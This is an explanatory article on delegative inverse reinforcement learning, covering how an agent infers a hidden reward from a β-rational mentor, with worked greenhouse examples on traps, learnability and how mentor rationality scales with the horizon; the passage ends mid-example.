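# Inferring a hidden reward from a mentor's actions in delegative inverse reinforcement learning

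## Inferring a goal from behaviour before 2017

Delegative inverse reinforcement learning (DIRL) is a mathematical model of a machine that must pursue a goal without ever observing its own score. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment theorist, introduced it in 2017. At any moment the machine can pass the next move to a mentor who knows the goal (Kosoy's word is "advisor"), and the actions it sees the mentor take are its only evidence about the goal. The model belongs to inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a goal from behaviour, and most of DIRL's ingredients were in use before 2017.

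### Reward, horizon and loss

Reinforcement learning divides the world into an agent, the robot or program that chooses actions, and an environment, which is everything that responds to them. In each round, the agent takes an action and the environment returns an observation. The history is the record of all actions and observations so far. A policy assigns a probability to every available action for each history. A reward between 0 and 1 scores each round, and the agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can. Most of the literature assumes that the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action.

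Since a run has no end, later rewards need smaller weights. Give a reward n rounds ahead the weight exp(-n/t). The number t is the horizon: with t = 100, a reward 100 rounds away counts for 37% of one now, and a reward 1,000 rounds away for almost nothing. Dividing the weighted total by the sum of the weights brings it back between 0 and 1. V is then the best value that any policy can obtain from a given history, and Q is the value of taking one particular action there and acting optimally afterwards:

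Q = (1 - exp(-1/t)) × reward of this round + exp(-1/t) × expected V after the action.

The loss of an action is V minus Q, the value the agent gives up by taking that action now, even if it acts optimally afterwards.

Suppose an automated greenhouse has three actions. Watering earns 1 for the round. Idling earns 0 for the round and does no lasting harm. Releasing weedkiller kills the plants, and every round from then on earns 0. The best policy always waters, so V is 1. With a horizon of t = 100, idling has a Q of 0.99 and a loss of 0.01, while weedkiller has a Q of 0 and a loss of 1. With a horizon of 1,000, the loss from idling shrinks to 0.001, but the loss from weedkiller is still 1. The poisoned greenhouse is a trap, an irreversible situation that loses a fixed share of all attainable value however long the horizon.

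### From a policy back to its reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from a policy, reversing the usual reinforcement learning problem of finding a good policy for a given reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the problem its standard form, which is to find the rewards that make the observed policy optimal. They characterised the full set of such rewards and derived three algorithms. Two assume that the learner knows the whole policy, and the third covers the more realistic case where it has only a finite set of recorded trajectories.

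The set of rewards that fit an observed policy is far too large. If every round gives the same reward whatever the agent does, every action in the greenhouse has a loss of 0, so watering and using weedkiller are both optimal. A constant reward therefore fits any behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the algebraic reason. The rewards that fit an observed policy are the solutions of a linear system, and the zero reward solves that system for every environment and every policy. The paper also concludes that an algorithm guaranteed to recognise an indifferent agent must misread agents that do care about something, because an indifferent agent could have behaved in exactly the same way.

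Excluding constant rewards is not enough to identify the reward. Suppose a learner sees a keeper who always waters. A reward of 1 for watering and 0 for idling explains this, but so does a reward of 1 for watering and 0.9 for idling. The two rewards lead to different choices only when the water supply fails and the keeper must either idle forever or make a repair that gives no reward for twenty rounds. At t = 100 the repair is worth about 0.82, compared with 0 for idling under the first reward and 0.9 under the second, so the first favours the repair and the second favours idling. A wrongly inferred reward can therefore fit the demonstrations perfectly and still fail in a new setting. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, still call IRL inherently ill-posed because many rewards explain the same behaviour.

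To choose among rewards that explain the same behaviour, Ng and Russell used heuristics that prefer the reward under which the observed policy outperforms other policies by the widest margin. This excludes constant rewards, whose margin is zero, but the preference for a wide margin comes from the algorithm's designer and carries no information about the demonstrator.

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) avoids part of the problem by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a driver's speed and distance from other cars. A learner whose average feature counts match the expert's then gets as much reward as the expert, whatever the true weights are. This is enough for a learner that will act in the same environment as the expert, but it doesn't identify the reward.

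### Demonstrators who make mistakes

These methods all rely on the demonstrator being optimal or close to it, but people are inconsistent and make mistakes. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) pointed out that margin methods perform poorly when no single reward makes the observed behaviour both optimal and clearly better than every alternative. Imperfect demonstrations often create this situation.

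The usual fix is to assume that the demonstrator sometimes errs, and that errors which lose more value are less likely. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, also called a softmax demonstrator, takes each action with probability proportional to exp(β Q), where β measures rationality. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the probability of the best action approaches 1. Only differences in Q matter, so an action whose Q is lower than the best action's by L is exp(-β L) times as likely.

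In the greenhouse example with t = 100, a keeper with β = 100 waters with probability 73% in each round, idles with probability 27%, and uses the weedkiller with a probability of order 10^-44. With β = 1, the keeper waters with probability 42%, idles with probability 42%, and poisons the plants with probability 16%, so the plants survive for about six rounds on average. The formula makes mistakes rarer the more reward they lose, but β determines whether serious mistakes are rare enough. Kosoy's later condition on the mentor, β-rationality, keeps this exponential but replaces the equation with an upper bound.

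Noise also lets a learner reject the constant reward, because the frequency of the keeper's mistakes indicates how much the keeper minds making them. If all actions had the same Q, a Boltzmann keeper would take each of the three a third of the time. So when a learner compares the hypothesis "the keeper values watering, with β = 100" with "the keeper is indifferent", each watering multiplies the odds for the first by 2.2 and each idle round divides them by 1.2. After 73 rounds of watering and 27 of idling, the odds for the first have grown by a factor of more than 10^22.

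*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that the constant-reward example, which fails under maximum-entropy models, has misled people into thinking that rewards can never be identified. Some ambiguity does remain. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that even a fully known Boltzmann policy determines the reward only up to certain transformations.

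*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) starts with a prior probability for each candidate reward and updates it on the expert's actions. This produces a probability distribution over rewards, so the method doesn't need a heuristic to choose a single one. It assumes that the dynamics of the environment are known and only the reward is uncertain.

For a deterministic environment, Ziebart and colleagues instead make the probability of a whole path proportional to the exponential of the total reward along it. They derive this from the principle of maximum entropy by choosing, from all the distributions that match the expert's average feature counts, the one that adds no further preference between paths.

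In their example, three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch of road. If the driver picks each turn by its Q-value, the separate route has a 50% probability and the other two have 25% each, whereas all three are equally likely if the driver picks whole routes. The action-by-action model therefore favours routes with fewer forks, even when the rewards are equal.

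To test whether this matters, they fitted both models to GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles, and compared the predicted routes with held-out trips. The predicted routes matched 78.8% of the distance under the path model and 77.3% under the action model, a small but statistically significant difference. On average, the path model gave the recorded routes nearly three times the probability that the action model did (a geometric mean calculated from the reported log probabilities).

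Later work often does not distinguish between the two. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), for instance, describes maximum-entropy IRL as equivalent to modelling people as Boltzmann rational. It adds that practitioners prefer the maximum-entropy method because it scales better to high-dimensional problems, though it yields a single estimate where Bayesian IRL yields a distribution. DIRL is closer to the Bayesian version. Its assumption about the mentor compares the actions available at one history, and its agent needs the whole distribution to judge how uncertain it is before deciding whether to ask.

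### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

The methods described so far assume that the human acts as if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected that this is a bad way to teach. Someone who makes coffee efficiently never shows the robot where the spare beans are, or what to do when the pot stays on the hotplate too long. They also noted that a robot shouldn't adopt the human's reward as its own, because it should fetch the coffee for the human, not want to drink it. This is easy to fix by having the robot maximise reward for the human.

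Their proposal, cooperative IRL, is a two-player game. At the start, a state of the world and a parameter θ that fixes the reward are drawn at random. The human sees θ, while the robot knows only the probability distribution it was drawn from. In each round, both players see the state, act, observe each other's action, and receive the same reward. The players need no separate incentive to teach or learn, since doing so raises their shared reward.

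In one of their small examples, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 - θ. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot initially treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. A human who considers only their own two items makes two paperclips, because paperclips are worth slightly more. The robot infers that θ is above 0.5, with an average of 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips, for a combined total of 47.8. If the human had made one of each, and the robot understood this to mean that the items were worth nearly the same, it would have made 50 of each, for a total of 51. The human's items would have been worth 0.04 less, but the robot's would have been worth 3.2 more.

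So expert demonstration, which classical IRL assumes, is generally not part of the best joint strategy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that finding the best joint strategy reduces to a planning problem for a single decision-maker with partial information, and that the robot needs to remember only the current state and its current belief about θ. The result assumes that the human and the robot can coordinate perfectly before the human learns θ, though Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a real system would have to work without such coordination.

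Kosoy describes DIRL as a special case of cooperative IRL. In both, one party knows the reward, the other doesn't, and both are judged by that reward. But the DIRL mentor acts only when asked, and follows a noisily rational rule that Kosoy assumes instead of deriving it as the best way to teach. This is somewhat less efficient, but the mentor and agent don't need to agree on signals beforehand. The match is also inexact because the description of a cooperative IRL game includes the rules by which the world changes, whereas the DIRL agent has to learn them along with the reward.

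### Asking for help, and worlds with traps

Clouse (1997) studied reinforcement learners that ask a teacher for help. Kosoy names that work as a precursor, but notes that she found few theoretical results in the related literature and that nearly all of it considered only MDPs.

In IRL, the demonstrations were usually all collected before learning began. *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* criticises this practice because a learner that already has some data can identify which further data would help. Its algorithm, built on Bayesian IRL and supported by a theoretical analysis, asks the expert about the situations in which the expert's choice would be most informative. The purpose of these queries is to reduce the amount of data needed. A DIRL agent, by contrast, asks during the run about the situation it is in, and the mentor answers by taking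 an action that affects the environment.

Before 2017 there was little theory about traps, which are mistakes that an agent can't recover from. A learner that already knows the dynamics, as in Bayesian IRL, or has the road map, as in the taxi study, can work out which moves would be fatal without trying them. An agent that doesn't know its environment can't do this, and the common guarantees in reinforcement learning don't cover its case, because they assume that the agent can recover from any mistake or start again.

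Suppose the greenhouse has two unmarked taps, one for water and one for weedkiller, and the agent gets a single run. It earns nothing if it opens neither tap, and if it opens one, it has an even chance of earning nothing from then on. No policy gives it an expected value above one half, however long the horizon. A single action by a keeper who knows which tap is which would raise that value to nearly 1.

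## The 2017 setting: a hidden reward and a mentor who can be handed the next move

Kosoy's 2017 post *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* turns this kind of help into a protocol. The agent has a finite set of ordinary actions and one extra move, written ⊥, which hands the current round to the mentor, a step Kosoy calls delegation. The mentor knows how the environment works and what the reward is.

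### One round of each kind

If the greenhouse with two unmarked taps also had a camera, the agent would see at the end of every round whether the leaves were green or brown.

Suppose the agent opens the left tap itself. The environment responds, and the agent receives the camera picture and a blank where the mentor's action would otherwise appear, because the mentor plays no part in the round.

Suppose the agent plays ⊥ instead. The mentor looks at the history so far and picks a tap, with some randomness. If it picks the left one, the tap has the same effect as if the agent had opened it, and the agent receives the picture together with the record "left tap". The mentor can't pass the round back, so every delegation ends in an ordinary action.

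The agent doesn't observe its reward in either round. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment sends back a number, and a hypothesis that predicts the wrong number soon loses credibility. In DIRL, the reward is a function of the history, and the agent doesn't know which function. It can calculate what its history would be worth under each candidate, but it can't work out which candidate is right from the camera alone, because green leaves are good only if the keeper wants the plants alive.

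The reward depends on which actions reach the environment, not on who chose them, so delegating lowers it only when the mentor makes mistakes. Kosoy gives an example with the same structure as watering, idling and using weedkiller. A mentor who meets Kosoy's rationality condition almost never takes the fatal action, but may idle nearly as often as work, because one idle round loses so little value over a long horizon. An agent that always delegated could therefore count on only slightly more than half the attainable value. An agent that watches until it can tell which action the mentor favours, and then takes that action itself, gets nearly all of it. Kosoy adds that the main result still holds when each delegation carries an explicit penalty.

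The protocol is idealised in at least two ways. The mentor must be available in every round, and asking has no side effects, although a real person would remember being asked.

### What a hypothesis contains

A hypothesis in DIRL is a complete account with three parts: how the environment responds to actions, what the reward is, and how the mentor would act. The agent compares hypotheses by Bayes' rule. If the mentor takes action b and the agent then observes o, the odds between hypotheses 1 and 2 change as follows:

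new odds = old odds × (P₁(mentor takes b) / P₂(mentor takes b)) × (P₁(o after b) / P₂(o after b)).

When the agent acts for itself, the middle factor drops out. The reward doesn't appear in the formula. It matters only because each hypothesis pairs a reward with a mentor policy that is sensible for that reward. If two hypotheses had the same environment and the same mentor policy but different rewards, no evidence could distinguish them.

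Suppose the agent doesn't know which of two taps carries water or whether the keeper wants living plants or bare ground. It has four hypotheses, each with a prior probability of 25%. Under each, the mentor opens the tap that serves the keeper's purpose with probability 90%. A 10% error rate is far too high for Kosoy's condition at long horizons, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. The agent delegates, the mentor opens the left tap, and the leaves stay green.

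| Water tap | Keeper wants | Mentor's likely choice | Before | After seeing the mentor's choice | After seeing green leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Living plants | Left | 25% | 45% | 90% |
| Right | Living plants | Right | 25% | 5% | 0% |
| Left | Bare ground | Right | 25% | 5% | 10% |
| Right | Bare ground | Left | 25% | 45% | 0% |

After seeing the mentor's choice but before seeing the leaves, the agent still gives even odds on which tap carries water and on what the keeper wants, but it is already 90% sure that the left tap is the one to open. When it sees green leaves, it learns which tap carries water and becomes much more certain of the keeper's goal. If the agent had opened the left tap itself and seen green leaves, it would have learned which tap carries water but nothing about the goal. It would also have had a 50% chance of doing the opposite of what the keeper wanted.

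The mentor's habits can also be uncertain. Two hypotheses may have the same taps and goal but differ on whether the mentor errs once in ten rounds or once in a hundred, and a string of errors would make the higher error rate more likely.

### What the agent knows in advance

The agent starts with a list of hypotheses that is countable, meaning it is either finite or can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. One hypothesis must be true, and the mentor must satisfy the rationality condition under all of them. The agent also knows the horizon t.

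The environments on the list can give the next observation a probability that depends on the entire history, so they don't have to be Markov decision processes (MDPs). For example, a pipe might burst the thousandth time someone opens the tap, or a pest might return 300 rounds after a careless watering. The agent may never face the same situation twice, so it can't rely on the usual strategy of trying each action several times in each state. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) narrows the setting to finitely many hypotheses about an MDP with finitely many states to obtain explicit bounds.

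Requiring the truth to be on the list is a strong assumption. Each hypothesis includes the mentor, so the list must contain an exact probabilistic description of the person who answers the calls. Kosoy's later overview of her research programme, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), treats the failure of this assumption as one of the main unsolved problems. An agent with limited computing power can usually consider only hypotheses that are feasible to simulate, and there is no reason to expect any of these to describe the real world exactly.

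### Two buttons

An agent without help can be stuck even when its short list of hypotheses includes the true one. The choice between the two unmarked taps is an example, restated here with two buttons, A and B. Pressing the good button earns 1 in every round from then on, and pressing the bad one earns 0 in every round from then on. The good button is A under hypothesis X and B under hypothesis Y.

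The two hypotheses produce identical observations until the first press, so the probability p that the agent's first press is A is the same under both. The agent's value is at most p under X and at most 1 - p under Y, while an agent that knew the truth would get 1 under either. The two shortfalls add up to at least 1, so one of them is at least one half, however much computing power the agent has.

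An agent that knew which hypothesis was true could press the good button, but this agent has to do well under both. Suppose each hypothesis also includes a mentor who presses the good button with probability 1 - δ. An agent that delegates the first round then gets an expected value of 1 - δ under either hypothesis. If δ shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows, so does the shortfall from the optimal value.

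Kosoy describes two common ways of proving guarantees without a mentor. One is to assume the environment has no traps. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) allows very general environments but requires that an agent can always recover most of the value by switching to the best policy. The other is to divide time into episodes. Some episodic methods reset the environment after each episode, and others compare the agent only with the best it could do in the current episode, starting from the situation its earlier choices created. Under the second kind of method, an agent that poisons the greenhouse in the first episode still matches the best possible result in every later episode, because no policy can earn any reward once the greenhouse is poisoned.

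Algorithms built for such guarantees tend to fall into every trap they encounter, because they eventually try everything as they explore. Kosoy argues that this is unacceptable for surgery or an expensive spacecraft unless the algorithm can train in a reliable simulation.

### The opposite failure

An agent can avoid traps by never trying anything it suspects of being one, which Kosoy calls "Bayesian paranoia". Suppose the greenhouse earns 0.5 per round, and a lever might open the vents and raise this permanently to 0.6. The agent gives a 20% probability that the lever instead kills all the plants, reducing the reward to 0. Pulling it has an expected reward of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 per round, which is less than 0.5, so the agent leaves it alone. It then sees nothing that could change the 20%, and makes the same decision in every later round. If the lever does open the vents, the agent earns 0.1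 less per round than it could have, however long the horizon.

The agent has made no mistake, given its prior. With a 10% prior on the fatal hypothesis, it would pull the lever for an expected value of 0.54 and lose everything if that hypothesis were true. A different prior only changes which of the two worlds the agent fails in. This problem is general. A participant in the discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a paper on the dangers of exploration, remarks that almost every policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior.

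Delegating to a mentor lets the agent test whether the lever is harmless or fatal, with little risk in either case. A mentor who knows the lever is harmless will soon pull it when the agent delegates, but if the lever is fatal, the mentor will almost certainly leave it alone. The agent has no reason to fear delegating, because under every hypothesis it considers, the mentor has at most a tiny chance of causing a disaster.

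### The definition of learnable

The guarantee that Kosoy wants is that the agent does almost as well as possible whichever hypothesis is true. Number the hypotheses by k. Let V_k(t) be the best value attainable from the start under hypothesis k at horizon t, and let V_k(π, t) be the expected value of policy π under the same hypothesis. Take a family of policies that contains one policy π_t for each horizon. The family learns the list if, for every k,

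V_k(t) - V_k(π_t, t) → 0 as t → ∞.

A list is learnable if some family of policies learns it. Neither the two-button list nor the pair of hypotheses about the lever is learnable without a mentor.

The benchmark V_k(t) is the value an agent would get if it knew hypothesis k from the start. Such an agent gains nothing from a mentor, so adding one doesn't raise the benchmark.

The definition only concerns value, so an agent can meet it without finding out which hypothesis is true, as long as it would do equally well acting on any of the hypotheses it can't tell apart. The limit is taken separately for each k, so the list can still count as learnable even if one hypothesis needs a horizon of a thousand before the shortfall drops below 1% and another needs a horizon of a trillion.

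Because values lie between 0 and 1, the shortfall is a share of the maximum possible reward. The discount weights add up to roughly t, so a shortfall of 0.1 at t = 1,000 amounts to about 100 rounds of full reward, and a shortfall of 0.01 at t = 1,000,000 amounts to about 10,000 rounds. The total regret can therefore keep growing while the shortfall goes to zero, as long as the regret grows more slowly than t.

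### A different policy for each horizon

Kosoy compares learnability with sublinear regret, as Jan Leike defined it in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A fixed policy has sublinear regret if the reward it has lost after m rounds grows more slowly than m. Such a policy is good at all sufficiently late times, so it can be chosen without knowing how long the run will be. In DIRL, by contrast, both the agent's policy and the mentor's may depend on t.

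This matters even when there is nothing to learn. Suppose an agent knows exactly how its seedlings grow. The seedlings earn nothing in the nursery, and the agent can plant them out only once. If it does so after n rounds, they earn 1 - 1/(n+1) in every later round. With t = 10,000, the agent can wait 100 rounds and get about 98% of the maximum. With t = 1,000,000, it can wait 1,000 rounds and get about 99.8%. A policy that may depend on t therefore gets arbitrarily close to the maximum as t grows.

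A fixed policy doesn't have this option. If it plants after 100 rounds, it loses about 1% of the reward in every later round, so its regret grows in proportion to elapsed time, and an agent that waited longer would eventually overtake it. The same happens for any other waiting time, and a policy that never plants earns nothing. Leike's thesis makes the general point that without recoverability, even the policy that maximises discounted reward can have linear regret, because a short-sighted choice may be irreversible. Under Kosoy's definition, a list with a single hypothesis is always learnable.

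For DIRL, the dependence on t matters most because the mentor makes mistakes. A reader of *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* objected that the regret should be linear, because a mentor who errs at random has some positive probability of falling into a trap. For a fixed policy the objection is correct, since a trap with probability p gives an expected loss of about p × t over t rounds. Kosoy replied that in her setting the probability depends on the horizon. If it falls from 10% at t = 1,000 to 1% at t = 1,000,000, the expected loss rises from 100 rounds to 10,000 but shrinks as a share of the total.

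The reply holds up, but it requires the mentor to become more careful as a longer horizon raises the stakes. If the mentor's chance of ruining everything stays at one in a thousand however long the horizon is, the shortfall may never drop below about a thousandth.

The designer also has to choose t before the run begins. The guarantee describes a series of agents, each built for a longer horizon than the last, rather than a single agent that keeps improving over time. It doesn't cover the millionth round of an agent built for t = 1,000. The same is true of the 2019 algorithm, whose parameters depend on the discount rate. Kosoy considers the exact form of discounting unimportant and expects much the same theorems if all rewards up to round t count equally and later ones don't count at all.

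### From one successful policy to a Bayesian agent

A list of hypotheses is learnable if some family of policies succeeds on it, but the definition doesn't include a way to find that family. Kosoy's Proposition 1 identifies one when the list is countable. Given any prior that assigns every hypothesis on the list a positive probability, a family of policies learns the list if the policy for each t is Bayes-optimal, meaning it has the highest expected value when averaged over the prior.

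The proof compares the Bayesian agent with a family of policies that is already known to learn the list:

1. Choose a small number ε. Even if the list is infinite, finitely many hypotheses carry at least 1 - ε of the prior probability.
2. For a large enough t, the known policy falls short by at most ε under each of those finitely many hypotheses. The remaining hypotheses can add at most ε to its average shortfall, because no shortfall exceeds 1. Its average shortfall is therefore at most 2ε.
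3. The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest average value, so its average shortfall is also at most 2ε.
4. No policy can beat the best attainable value under any hypothesis, so shortfalls are never negative and can't cancel out. A hypothesis with prior probability q contributes q times its shortfall to the average. Its shortfall is therefore at most 2ε/q.

Since q is fixed and ε can be arbitrarily small, the shortfall goes to zero for every hypothesis. The lower a hypothesis's prior, the smaller the average shortfall has to be to give the same guarantee. For example, to guarantee a shortfall below 0.1 under a hypothesis with a prior of 1%, the average shortfall has to be below 0.001.

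This result doesn't contradict the example of the paranoid agent, because the lever's two hypotheses don't form a learnable list. When a list is learnable, Proposition 1 rules out permanent paranoia for every prior that gives each hypothesis some probability. This matters because a Bayes-optimal agent is by definition optimal only on average over the hypotheses in its list, but it has to act in one world. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives this as a reason for wanting guarantees that hold under each hypothesis.

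Proposition 1 is of little direct help in building an agent. When there may be traps, even approximating the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard for a small number of deterministic hypotheses, so there is probably no efficient general method. The proposition is mainly useful in proofs, because we can show that the Bayesian agent succeeds by finding any policy that succeeds, however crude.

### From finite lists to infinite ones

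Proposition 2 makes the search for that policy easier. If every finite part of a countable list is learnable, so is the whole list.

The proof combines many families of policies into one. For each k, there is a family that learns the first k hypotheses, so beyond some horizon t_k its shortfall is at most 1/(k+1) under each of them. The thresholds t_k can be chosen to increase without limit. For each horizon t, the combined family uses the policy that the k-th family prescribes for t, where k is the largest index with t_k ≤ t.

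The chosen policy eventually takes every hypothesis on the list into account. Once t passes t_50, for example, it accounts for the fiftieth, and its shortfall under that hypothesis is at most 1/51. As t increases further, the bound falls to 1/52, 1/53 and so on towards zero.

The construction works only because policies may depend on t. The designer chooses a family before the run, according to the horizon, and the agent does not switch families during it. At any given horizon, the chosen policy has no guarantee for hypotheses further down the list, and the agent may do very badly if one of them is true. The proof also does not show how quickly the thresholds grow.

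Given both propositions, Kosoy needs to find a successful policy only for finite lists. This requires a mentor whose actions help the agent tell the hypotheses apart. If the mentor presses the two buttons at random under both hypotheses, the agent learns nothing from the mentor's choice and is no better off than it would be without a mentor.

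## How rational the mentor must be

To rule out mentors who choose at random, Kosoy imposes a condition called strict β-rationality, which limits how often the mentor may choose an action according to how much value the action loses. Let α(a) be the probability that the mentor takes action a at a given history, and max α the probability of the mentor's most likely action there. The mentor is strictly β-rational if, at every history and for every action,

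α(a) ≤ exp(β(Q(a) - V)) × max α.

The loss of an action a is V minus Q(a), and an action with loss L can be at most exp(-βL) times as likely as the mentor's most likely action. In the greenhouse with t = 100, idling has a loss of 0.01 and using weedkiller has a loss of 1. A mentor with β = 100 can idle at most 37% as often as they water, and can use weedkiller at most 4 × 10^-44 times as often as they water.

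### A cap on each action

The Boltzmann-rational keeper with β = 100 idles exactly 37% as often as they water. Like every Boltzmann mentor, this keeper meets Kosoy's condition with its two sides equal. A keeper who always waters also meets the condition, as does one who idles once a week, because it only sets a maximum for each probability rather than fixing it as the Boltzmann formula does.

A faultless mentor is β-rational for every β, and a mentor who is β-rational for one β is also β-rational for every smaller β. A designer who understates β therefore still makes a true claim about the mentor, though perhaps one too weak to be useful. Overstating β may make the claim false. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry for ordinary Bayesian IRL, where β is instead part of an exact formula. Its experiments paired four kinds of gridworld expert,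 from random to optimal, with each of four assumed values of β. A slight underestimate of the expert's rationality seemed to do less harm than an overestimate, though the outcome also depended on the amount of data.

Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, identifies the assumptions needed to get the exact formula. The main one is independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the ratio between the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference between their Q-values. With three actions a, b and c, the ratio of a to c must equal the ratio of a to b times the ratio of b to c, so adding two differences in Q must multiply the corresponding ratios. If better actions must also be more likely, only an exponential does this, which gives softmax probabilities. Pitis offers these assumptions as rules for designing an agent and doesn't claim that people follow them.

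Kosoy's condition requires neither assumption. Suppose three actions have losses of 0, 0.001 and 0.01, and β is 100. A Boltzmann mentor takes them in the proportions 100 : 90 : 37. A β-rational mentor may take them in the proportions 100 : 0 : 30, never taking the second-best action but often taking the worst. A β-rational mentor may also use only one of two equally good taps, whereas a Boltzmann mentor would use both equally often.

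The condition still depends on how the designer divides behaviour into actions. Pitis notes that independence of irrelevant alternatives breaks down when some actions are similar or redundant, and such actions can also make a mentor fail this condition. For example, the keeper waters 73% of the time and idles 27%. If four identical watering cans replace the one, and the keeper first decides whether to water and then picks a can at random, each can has a probability of about 18%. Idling is then the most likely single action, so the keeper no longer meets the condition for any positive β, even though the plants get as much water as before.

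### What the cap implies

The four cans cause a failure because a β-rational mentor's most likely action must be optimal. For that action, the inequality requires the probability to be at most exp(-βL) times itself, which is possible for any positive β only if L is 0.

The inequality also limits how much value a delegated round can lose. To find the mentor's expected loss, multiply each action's probability by its loss and add up the results. Each action contributes at most L × exp(-βL). This product is small when L is small, because the mistake is cheap, and also when L is large, because the mistake is rare. It peaks at L = 1/β, where it equals 1/(eβ), with e ≈ 2.718. If there are |A| actions, the expected loss is therefore at most

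|A| / (eβ).

For three actions and β = 100, the limit is 0.011. The Boltzmann keeper's actual expected loss is about 0.003, because idling is the only mistake they make noticeably often.

Rearranged, the inequality says what an action's probability reveals about its loss:

L ≤ ln(max α / α(a)) / β.

With β = 100, an action that the mentor takes half as often as the favourite has a loss of at most 0.007, and one taken a tenth as often has a loss of at most 0.023. If the mentor never takes an action, the formula sets no limit on its loss. A tap that the keeper never touches might carry weedkiller or the same water as the other tap. For a Boltzmann mentor the formula would be an equation, so rarity would measure how bad an action is. For a β-rational mentor it gives only an upper bound, so a frequent action must be nearly optimal but a rare one may be good or bad. The agent can cope with this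 because it needs only one good action.

The agent usually can't estimate these probabilities by counting, since the same history may never occur twice. Instead, it uses the inequality to limit which hypotheses it considers. A hypothesis must not describe a mentor who often takes an action that would be fatal if that hypothesis were true.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied learners that assume Boltzmann choice when the demonstrator follows another rule. They proved that, when the demonstrator gives every action some probability, such a learner infers a reward with the right optimal policies if and only if the demonstrator's most likely actions in each state are exactly the optimal ones. A β-rational mentor who prefers one of two equally good taps does not meet this condition, so the learner will conclude that the other tap is worse.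 But the learner will then use the preferred tap, which is optimal.

So with unlimited demonstrations in every state, a learner could act optimally whatever the size of β. Skalse and Abate's result concerns this limit of infinite data, but a DIRL agent has only one run, and each demonstration in it can lose reward or end in a trap. β therefore matters to a DIRL agent, because it affects how clearly the mentor's choices favour good actions and how often they are disastrous.

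### Why β has to grow with the horizon

Kosoy's theorem assumes that β divided by t^(2/3) increases without limit as t grows. The exponent 2/3 comes from a balance in the proof between the agent's own mistakes and those the mentor makes when asked. A mentor with β = t^(3/4) meets the assumption, but one with β = 1,000 × t^(2/3) or a constant β does not. Because the assumption is about growth, no value of β at a single horizon can satisfy or violate it.

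A growing β is unusual. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes the standard approach as using one fixed β for the overall noisiness of human feedback. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that a β that goes to infinity over time could represent a person who explores at first and later settles down. In DIRL, β is higher for a mentor whose agent has a longer horizon, but it doesn't rise during a run.

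Some of this growth is only a change of units. Kosoy considers an environment where the reward depends only on the latest action and observation, so no choice has lasting effects. The mentor there chooses by softmax on the next reward with a constant parameter c, so an action earning d less than the best one is exp(-c × d) times as likely. One round carries about 1/t of the total weight, so the action's loss is about d/t. Multiplying this loss by β gives c × d if β is about c × t. This mentor's β therefore grows in proportion to t, which is faster than the theorem requires.

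With c = 1, for example, the mentor idles 37% as often as they water, whatever the horizon. Their β still rises from 1,000 at t = 1,000 to 1,000,000 at t = 1,000,000, because a wasted round becomes a smaller share of the total.

The loss from a trap, by contrast, doesn't shrink as the horizon grows. A keeper who looked only at the next reward would be indifferent between idling and using weedkiller, since both earn 0 this round, and would soon kill the plants. To be β-rational in a world with traps, the mentor has to consider the whole future and become much less likely to take a fatal action as t increases.

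The limits below are for t = 1,000,000 and β = t^(3/4), which is about 31,600. The middle column gives the loss from a mistake that wastes the stated number of rounds.

| Cost of the mistake | Loss | Highest probability relative to the favourite action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 0.000001 | 97% |
| 10 rounds | 0.00001 | 73% |
| 100 rounds | 0.0001 | 4% |
| 1,000 rounds | 0.001 | 2 in 10^14 |
| All future reward | 1 | Less than 10^-13,733 |

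The mentor can be almost indifferent to wasting one round, but must practically never waste a thousand.

### Three actions over a million rounds

Kosoy illustrates the condition with three actions. Action 0 springs a trap, and every round from then on earns 0. Action 1 earns 0 for the round and action 2 earns 1, and neither has any other effect. Her example gives only rates of growth, so the values used here, again t = 1,000,000 and β ≈ 31,600, are illustrative.

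The chance that the mentor triggers the trap is below exp(-31,600) in any given round, and it is negligible even over a million rounds. But the mentor may take action 1, which is useless, up to 97% as often as action 2, which is useful. At that limit, it takes action 1 about 49% of the time and action 2 about 51%. If a mentor at that limit made every move, the value would be about 0.51.

The agent starts with six hypotheses, one for each way of assigning the three roles to the three actions. It delegates until it can tell which action the mentor favours, then takes that action itself.

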